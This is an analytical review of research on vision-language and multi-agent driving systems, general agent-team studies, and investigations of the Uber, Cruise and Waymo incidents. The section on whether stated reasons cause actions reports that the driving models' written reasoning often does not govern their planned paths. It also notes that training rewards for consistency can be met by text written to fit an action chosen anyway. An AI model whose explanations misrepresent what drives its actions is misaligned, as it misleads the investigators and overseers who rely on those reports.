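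On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, the Driver's predicted position after three seconds was on average 0.93 metres from the human driver's actual position. A single VLM that predicted the path without a Navigator was off by 1.25 metres. Tao and colleagues conclude that the Navigator's reasoning improves planning.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. The single VLM had eight billion parameters, and Tao and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to it, whereas they trained all of the Driver's weights. They also tested the Driver with some inputs removed, but never without the Navigator's text, which would have shown whether the reasoning helped.

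The removals that were tested suggest that much of the accuracy comes from something other than the split between reasoning and path prediction. Removing the Driver's camera image raised its average error over six seconds only from 1.285 to 1.288 metres, while removing the command raised it to 1.476. The image may matter so little because the Navigator has already described the scene in words. But the command is derived from the path that the human driver went on to take, and one of its six values is to slow down or stop, so it reveals part of what the Driver is supposed to predict. The score also uses whichever of six predicted paths is closest to the human's, and a car on the road would have to choose without knowing that path. Splitting reasoning from path prediction may still be a good design, but these results are weak evidence for it.

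### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

Developers often present a driving model's text as an explanation of what the car does. This can be true only if the text affects the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the reasoning of four models and having each plan a path from the edited text and the original images. Some edits changed the decision stated in the text, for example from nudging left past a truck stopped on the right to nudging right past a truck stopped on the left. Others deleted the text or replaced it with full stops.

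Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues subtracted the shift produced by a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the result with the shift produced by blanking the cameras. Separately, they checked whether the path ended on the side that the model's unedited reasoning had named. Three of the models ran on the same set of real driving events:

| Model | Shift when the decision is rewritten, as a share of the shift from blank cameras | Shift when the text is deleted, same scale | Path ends on the stated side |
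|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether text is present than on its content. In ORION, the fourth model, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to the content, but its stated direction predicts which side the path ends on no better than chance.

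AutoVLA's text matches its path 89% of the time even though what the text says has little influence on the path, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that one causes the other. In a version of DRIFT whose planner never receives input from the language model, the written comment still matched the planned speed 87.2% of the time, compared with 93.2% when the planner did receive it. The comments and the planner had both learned from the same expert driver. Yang and colleagues raised the consistency between reasoning and action from 62.15% to 97.20% by rewarding it in training, but a model can get that reward by writing text that fits an action it would have chosen anyway.

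Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak. That is right for AutoVLA and ORION but less clear for the Alpamayo models. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so even 19% of its effect can be large. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about two metres more than a paraphrase did. The direction test may also be too strict, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

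A planner that ignores false text and follows accurate camera images, as in these tests, is probably safer than one that follows the text. But then its text can't serve as an explanation, and a crash investigator may learn little from it about why the car acted as it did.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), changed the training instead of the text. It trained VLMs on about 50,000 recorded driving samples, with and without written reasoning, images, and basic facts such as the car's speed, past positions and route. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the basic facts lowered them a lot. A model trained on the basic facts alone, without images or reasoning, matched or beat one trained on all three.

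Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't determine the plan. Manalu and colleagues object that this method compares different trained models, so it can't show whether a particular model's plan depends on its own text. The two methods test different things, but neither supports treating the text as a reliable explanation of the model's decision.

### Do the answers depend on the image?

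A VLM that interprets scenes is useful only if its answers are based on what the images show. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 VLMs on 20,498 driving questions under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and no image. The VLMs scored about as well with no image as with clean ones. They also rarely mentioned that an image was damaged unless the question asked about it.

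The questions are part of the explanation. In the data Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement, so a model could score well by always giving that answer. They rebalanced the answers for their own test. The VLMs they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test a VLM than for judging what current ones can do.

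The problem with the questions persists. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), many reference answers in existing driving question sets cannot be worked out from the images alone, so a high score may partly reflect guessing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes testing this more directly by asking the same question with and without the visual evidence that would justify the answer. If a model gives the same confident answer both times, it is guessing at least when the evidence is missing.

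Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on three of their newer models and got a more encouraging result. They erased from the images the object a model had cited as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer cited the missing object, but the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

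Noticing an object is also easier than knowing whether it matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light is the reason the car keeps going. The pedestrian has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions about such differences, most of them yes-or-no, the best of 13 models got 70.6% right and four did worse than chance.

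Training a VLM to drive made it worse at these questions. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose VLMs built on the same language models. A developer who wants a scene interpreter might therefore do better to run a general-purpose VLM beside the driving model than to use a driving model that also answers questions.

Chembu and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a model answered and how accurately it planned a path. With at most 13 models, only a correlation above about 0.55 would be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model that answers well will drive well, and has to test the interpreter's effect on the car's actions separately.

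## Controlled comparisons and failure records from general-purpose agent systems

The driving experiments cover only a few ways of dividing work among agents. Researchers who study general-purpose agents, which search the web, write code or analyse company accounts, have compared many more, and have catalogued thousands of failures. How well their results apply to driving depends on how closely driving resembles those tasks.

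### One agent or several, on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements of language-model agents:

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Centralized: an orchestrator, itself a language model, divides the task among three sub-agents and checks their work, for up to five rounds.
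- Hybrid: the centralized arrangement, with some direct messages between the sub-agents.

They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of the nine on two more, which makes 260 configurations. The tools and task prompts stayed the same throughout, so a team could not win just because it had better information. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and the relative change with two of the other arrangements:

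| Task | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The structure of the tasks plausibly explains the two extremes. In financial analysis, one sub-agent can read company filings while another reads regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. A single agent searches one source after another and doesn't get far into any of them. In Minecraft crafting, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the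 recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. Messages about these unnecessary sub-tasks used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also meant to give every arrangement the same amount of computing, but their figures seem inconsistent with that. The centralized teams succeeded about as often as the single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%), yet their reported success per thousand tokens was a third as high, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and the losses in the table are stronger evidence against them than they first appear.

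### How firm the 45% threshold is

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They derived this threshold from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results, in which the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises.

The evidence for this exact threshold is weak. The term that produces it has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis but 0.105 after accounting for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant in the stricter analysis is the single agent's success rate on its own. That term mostly reflects the fact that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several.

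Some individual results also don't fit the 45% threshold. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% with an orchestrator. Single-agent scores on the command-line tasks were well below 45%, and adding an orchestrator still lowered them.

The full formula fits only modestly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add almost nothing. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations on the same benchmarks, but for three newer models it always picked the hybrid arrangement, which was never the best.

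The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the 45% figure because it agrees with the break-even condition. A better base system leaves less for an added agent to correct. The figure doesn't carry over to cars, since a driving stack that failed on half of its trips would not be used on public roads.

### What an amplification of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1, and centralized teams by 4.4. The 17.2 figure could be misread as 17 times as many wrong answers.

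Kim and colleagues used token counts from the agents' traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did, to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. On this measure, a single agent has the value 1. A separate measure divides the team's task failure rate by the single agent's. On average, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for centralized teams is 1.01.

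The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret for independent agents. They have the highest amplification, even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them in a separate count of error types.

In the regression, amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66), but the regression was unlikely to detect one. Kim and colleagues used the same amplification figure for each arrangement on every benchmark, so the regression had only five values and could barely separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements. Amplification did matter in combination with the single agent's success rate, with high-amplification arrangements losing more on tasks that one agent already did well.

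More narrowly, the results suggest that if a system has several agents, something should check their output before using it. Centralized teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks and independent ones on 37.0%. The orchestrator was especially good at restoring facts that an agent had dropped. Such omissions fell to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent. But coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, occur only in teams. Their rate was 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, which has the most complicated communication rules.

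### More agents, or one agent with several skills

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how performance changes as a group grows from one to eight copies of the same model. The copies discussed a question for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the first copy then gave the answer. Small models mostly got worse as the group grew, while larger ones tended to improve at first and then decline.

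A longer discussion also means more text to read, which can by itself make a model less accurate. To separate the effect of length from that of the discussion, Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that every group size had the same total length. Accuracy still rose and then fell as agents were added. On abstract algebra, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight, which suggests that the discussion itself causes some of the decline.

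However, each score comes from only 17 questions asked three times, so the peak at four agents is just six correct answers above the score for two. Li and colleagues also claim the inverted U only for systems in which at least two group sizes match or beat a single agent, which excludes cases where scores only decline. The models are old, and the best group size varied with the task. Kim and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall, with a peak at seven agents for one model and at fewer for a stronger one.

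A single agent can also take on all the roles of a multi-agent team. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrote each agent's role as a skill, a set of written instructions that a single agent can choose to follow. A team with a problem-splitter, a solver and a verifier became one model doing all three jobs in one call. Across three benchmarks, this used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. It stayed at 100% on the third benchmark, programming, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, so that score means little. The tests also used an old model, GPT-4o-mini.

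The replacement works only if the agents use the same model, share the whole history, and do work that fits into a sequence. It fails if the agents hold private information or need to sample answers independently. These conditions are a useful test of whether a car needs a given sub-agent. Three agents that run the same model on the same scene description could probably be one agent. A monitor that uses a different model and a separate camera can't be merged in this way, and it provides the kind of independence required in reliability theory.

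An agent can also have too many skills. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose well up to a critical size, after which its accuracy dropped sharply. Similar descriptions caused much of the confusion. In a car, "pass a parked van" and "pass a stopped bus" would be easy to mix up. Sorting the skills into categories and having the model choose a category first helped.

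### Knowing when to delegate

In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance how to divide the work. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) left this decision to a main agent, which could do a task alone or hand parts of it to sub-agents. They used 166 office-type tasks, such as preparing a literature survey, and wrote an ideal delegation plan for each. They judged that 89 tasks called for sub-agents and 77 did not.

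The eight models, all recent, often made the wrong choice about whether to delegate. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it. On the tasks where it delegated, its success rate was about a quarter lower than when it did the same tasks alone. MiniMax-M3 failed to delegate on 79.7% of the tasks that did call for it. Kimi K3, which delegated sparingly, was the only model to improve in success, steps and cost together. Ding and colleagues ran every model in software from Kimi K3's developer, which may have given it an advantage.

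They also gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ideal plans. It then succeeded on the delegated tasks about as often as when it worked alone. On the tasks it solved, it took about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much.

Ding and colleagues compared each run in which the main agent could delegate with its single-agent counterpart. The runs that allowed delegation did better in 625 cases and worse in 703. In 305 of the better runs and 254 of the worse ones, the main agent had not delegated anything. Ding and colleagues suggest that the delegation prompt sometimes helped the main agent find a better solution on its own, but ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the difference. When the main agent did delegate, 320 runs did better and 449 did worse. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was a sub-agent's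 mistake that the main agent passed on.

### How teams of agents fail

The best-known catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The traces covered coding, mathematics and general tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for the labelling. Kappa measures agreement between labellers beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement.

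The 14 types form three groups. The driving examples below are invented to show what each would look like in a car:

- System design failures include vague instructions, unclear roles and missing limits. A developer tells a scene interpreter to report blocked lanes but never says whether a bus at a stop counts, and the car pulls out round a bus while passengers are crossing in front of it.
- Misalignment between agents includes lost messages, conflicting aims and different pictures of the current state. The interpreter reports that a police officer is waving the lane through. By the time the planner uses the report, the officer has raised a palm to stop the traffic.
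- Verification failures are missing or inadequate checks on the output. A merging agent reports that it has finished, and the orchestrator hands back control without checking that the car is fully in its lane.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute 79% of the failures to problems of specification and coordination rather than the limits of the models. That figure describes teams that had already failed, so it doesn't show that a single agent would have succeeded on the same tasks. A comparison like Kim and colleagues' is better evidence on that question.

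In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks as debates between agents, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They classified 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models did most of the labelling, and on a sample of 200 debates their labels matched human ones well, with an F1 of 0.84 for the detailed categories.

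Failed recovery, in which the group doesn't correct an earlier mistake, appeared in 94.9% of these debates. This is close to true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has not recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Groups made at least one error in 91.2% of those debates too, but corrected their mistakes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%. The largest difference was in wrong framing that persisted through the debate, which appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

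Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. When most agents were wrong at the start, the group recovered only about a third of the time. A correct minority lost the argument more than twice as often as it won. The agents also grew more confident even when they were wrong, which is a reason not to weight a model's vote by its stated confidence.

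Giving the agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a hierarchy.

### Which results carry over to driving

None of these studies involved a vehicle. Kim and colleagues say they have not yet tested physical tasks such as robot control, and Pitre and colleagues studied agents that exchange answers rather than act in a shared environment. Whether the results transfer depends on which feature of driving is being considered.

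Driving is sequential, much like crafting in Minecraft. Each step of a lane change depends on where the last one left the car, so splitting the manoeuvre among several language models looks like a bad idea. Observation is easier to divide. One agent can read a temporary sign while another checks whether the vehicle behind is an ambulance, much as the financial sub-agents read different sources. This suggests delegating questions about the scene and keeping each manoeuvre with a single agent. The Minecraft result isn't evidence against dividing up work in general, though. An ordinary driving stack passes each step from perception to planning to control many times a second, without any discussion between them.

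Deadlines put teams at a greater disadvantage than the benchmarks show. MS-Eval gave each agent two hours. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7. Even if all three sub-agents always worked in parallel, the team would need more than nine turns' worth of time. If each turn took one second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 100 metres while the single agent worked and at least 128 metres while the team did.

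A car also has only one steering angle and one speed. Software agents can work in separate folders, and the main agent can discard bad results. Driving agents can't try two different paths, so the system has to settle any conflict before the car moves, and the benchmarks are too easy in this respect. But driving agents share a physical world, which provides evidence that a debate lacks. If an agent claims that the next lane is empty, ordinary code can check the claim against the lidar. Pitre and colleagues' result with evidence suggests that this check would help more than asking another language model, provided that the lidar doesn't share the fault that misled the agent.

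A benchmark gives full marks for a correct final answer even if errors occurred along the way, and nine out of ten successful debates contained an error. In a car, one of those errors could be a collision, which nobody can undo. Success rates from office tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often a team of agents would do harm on the road. It helps that a car can often slow down or stop while its components disagree, although stopping has its own risks.

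These differences make the negative results easier to apply to driving than the positive ones. Agents that interfere with each other even when they have unlimited time and their mistakes do little harm are unlikely to do better in traffic. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis depended on tasks that divide cleanly and on time to combine the results, and a moving car seldom has both.

### Messages with a fixed format

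The results apply less directly to an orchestrator written in ordinary code, such as the one in ROSE-Drive, because Kim and colleagues' teams and Pitre and colleagues' debaters all communicated in natural language. Kim and colleagues left out older coordination methods that rely on structured messages.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that when agents write to each other in free text, the receiver can't count on getting a message in the expected form. They trace most of MAST's verification failures to this problem. Meaning can also drift over several rounds even when no single message is clearly wrong.

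A typed interface removes much of the uncertainty because it fixes which fields a message has and which values each field may take. For the officer at the road works, the interpreter might have to send a gesture (go, stop or unclear), the lane it applies to and the time of the image. The orchestrator can then reject a message that names no lane or is more than half a second old. A free-text message such as "the officer seems to be letting cars through" would leave the planner to work out which cars and when.

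Code can also set the order in which components act and allow only one to control the speed at a time. If the components never debate, they can't persuade each other to abandon a correct answer. These measures address much of the second and third groups of failures in MAST.

The first group remains, because people can write bad rules in code as easily as in a prompt. ROSE-Drive's orchestrator started tasks in the wrong order until its developers added a rule. Given the same inputs, the code repeats a fault like this, so engineers can find it, fix it and rerun the test. A chain of language models may not repeat a mistake, and it is often hard to tell which agent caused it.

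A typed message can also pass every format check and still be wrong, as when the interpreter sends "go, lane 2" but the officer meant lane 3. And a fixed format has no field for situations that nobody foresaw, which are the kind developers want a language model to handle. An "unclear" value helps, as long as the car has a safe action to take when it receives one.

The case for typed interfaces still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment compared five ways of coordinating agents that forecast 100 prediction markets, but it didn't test message formats. No two of the five differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks, once with free text and once with fixed fields, and count each kind of failure.

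## What accidents and stoppages of deployed vehicles show

Vehicles on public roads already delegate parts of the driving, mostly to people and fixed software rather than to language models. Investigators, regulators and the companies have documented several failures of this delegation. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the failure was between a car and its safety operator. In San Francisco in 2023, it was between two functions of the same car. Waymo's problems during a power cut in 2025, and some of its problems with school buses, came from the interaction between a car and its remote staff.

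### Tempe: an emergency brake that waited for a person

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software made of her:

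| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
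| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it within about 29 metres.

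At 1.2 seconds the software recognised an emergency, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In terms of the break-even condition, Uber used the delay to reduce needless interventions and relied on the operator to catch real hazards.

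Uber's worry had some basis. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of those, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although that can also happen because the driver behind isn't paying attention.

But the software gave the operator no signal when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. By the end of it, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

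Uber had in effect delegated emergency braking to the operator. She had full authority to command the car, but there was nothing behind her if she missed a hazard. She had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes. (The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and US law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages.)

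The operator and the software were not independent safeguards, because a system that drives well most of the time makes the person watching it worse at noticing when it fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case.

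Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. A very simple orchestrator that followed the harder braking command would have solved the second problem, but it would also have let Volvo's false alarms through. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the conflict evidently had a solution. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

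### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and that the hit-and-run driver had caused the impact. The robotaxi slowed only slightly before it hit her. She then dropped out of view of the robotaxi's lidar, and a wheel ran over her before the robotaxi stopped, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

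The software then classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car drove towards the kerb instead of staying where it was. It moved about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition because it gets a damaged car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. In this case, a single classification was enough to make the car pull over, and no later check caught the mistake. Checking for obstacles on the way to the kerb would not have helped if the check relied on the lidar, which could no longer detect the woman.

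The stack had been tracking a pedestrian who vanished at the moment of impact, and this should have kept the car still. A reasonable fallback would have been a rule against moving after a collision while a recently tracked person is unaccounted for. As in Tempe, one part of the software had gathered the information and another part failed to use it.

A remote helper could not have intervened once the car was moving, because 20 feet at that speed takes about two seconds. The car would have had to wait for the helper before moving. A Waymo car did roughly this in Santa Monica in January 2026, after it hit a child, who suffered minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote employee called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The car blocked a lane while it waited, a minor problem compared with the harm in San Francisco.

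### The power cut: one check for a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that the cars' requests to remote staff for confirmation spiked, and that the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

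San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA, gives a harsher account, saying that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo or the emergency services had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials also cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The number of cars involved would be lower if some stopped more than once.

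A Waymo product director told San Francisco's supervisors that the cars had coped well early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars made remote checks, which increasingly overloaded the system.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a one-minute answer once every two hours, which keeps about eight staff busy. Now suppose that during a power cut, each car reaches a dark traffic signal and needs help after every five minutes of driving. If 70 staff are available, they can give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every 14 minutes and spends nine of those minutes standing still. Seventy staff are far more than a normal day requires, but they can't keep up when every car needs help for the same reason at the same time. This is a common-cause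 failure across the fleet rather than within one car.

The remote check could only keep a car from crossing until somebody confirmed that it should. This does almost no harm when it affects one car at one junction, but across a whole fleet it was enough to block streets.

The cars lacked a good rule for what to do when no answer came. Stopping in the lane was the wrong default in a city where many traffic signals were out, and the base stack already had a procedure for crossing intersections with dark signals. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to its depots in waves.

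Another fallback, the Waymo hotline that emergency crews can call when a stalled robotaxi is in their way, failed along with the first. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, an official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

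Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Its main fix is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, much as AgentMoT's classifier skipped calls that were unlikely to change anything. It helps less in an event that nobody has planned for, such as an earthquake that leaves debris on hundreds of streets. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which is a more general measure.

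Another weakness is that each car's request for help may be reasonable by itself but not account for the other cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if both the cars and the remote help treat each vehicle as independent. The orchestrators in the simulator experiments have the same limitation, since each manages a single car.

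### School buses: a wrong priority and a wrong answer

Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses for at least two reasons. Waymo described the first, a software problem, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

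The feature had been there before without causing this problem. It became a hazard when a component it relied on changed. The feature could command the car to move, and the rule about staying stopped for a school bus did not reliably override it.

Waymo's new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over moving out of the way. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

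The second reason was a remote helper's answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence in its preliminary findings:

1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
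2. Three passenger cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger car drove past.
5. An employee in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and has not said why the employee gave that answer.

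Formally, the employee could only provide information, and the car's own software decided what to do with it. But the one-word answer removed the reason for staying stopped, so in practice it released the car. This is a real instance of the road works example, in which a planner applies a sound rule to a false fact. It also bears on the dispute between Waymo and Koopman over whether such staff merely advise, because the car had stopped correctly before it requested help and then acted on a wrong answer.

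The wording of the question made the answer harder to check. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have let the software compare each answer with what the cameras showed. The system also lacked a fallback rule for when the answer and the cameras conflicted, such as staying stopped until the car's own cameras no longer detect a stop arm. With that rule, the car would occasionally wait a long time behind something that only looks like a school bus.

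Waymo had finished installing its software fix almost two months before this incident. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents under review came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A fix to the software's priorities would not prevent a remote employee from giving a wrong answer, so the later incidents don't necessarily mean that the original fault remained. NHTSA has yet to determine their causes.

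### How often cars use remote help

These failures are harder to judge because there is no public count of how often remote help works. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistance, including how often their staff intervene. None of them disclosed how often, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

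Staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how often vehicles request remote help. Waymo says that its vehicles drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping about 70 remote staff on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 staff hours a week. If each request took one minute and staff worked without pause, they could answer about 1.8 requests per ride, or one every six miles. The true figure is presumably well below that, since a service needs spare staff for busy periods, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate how far below.

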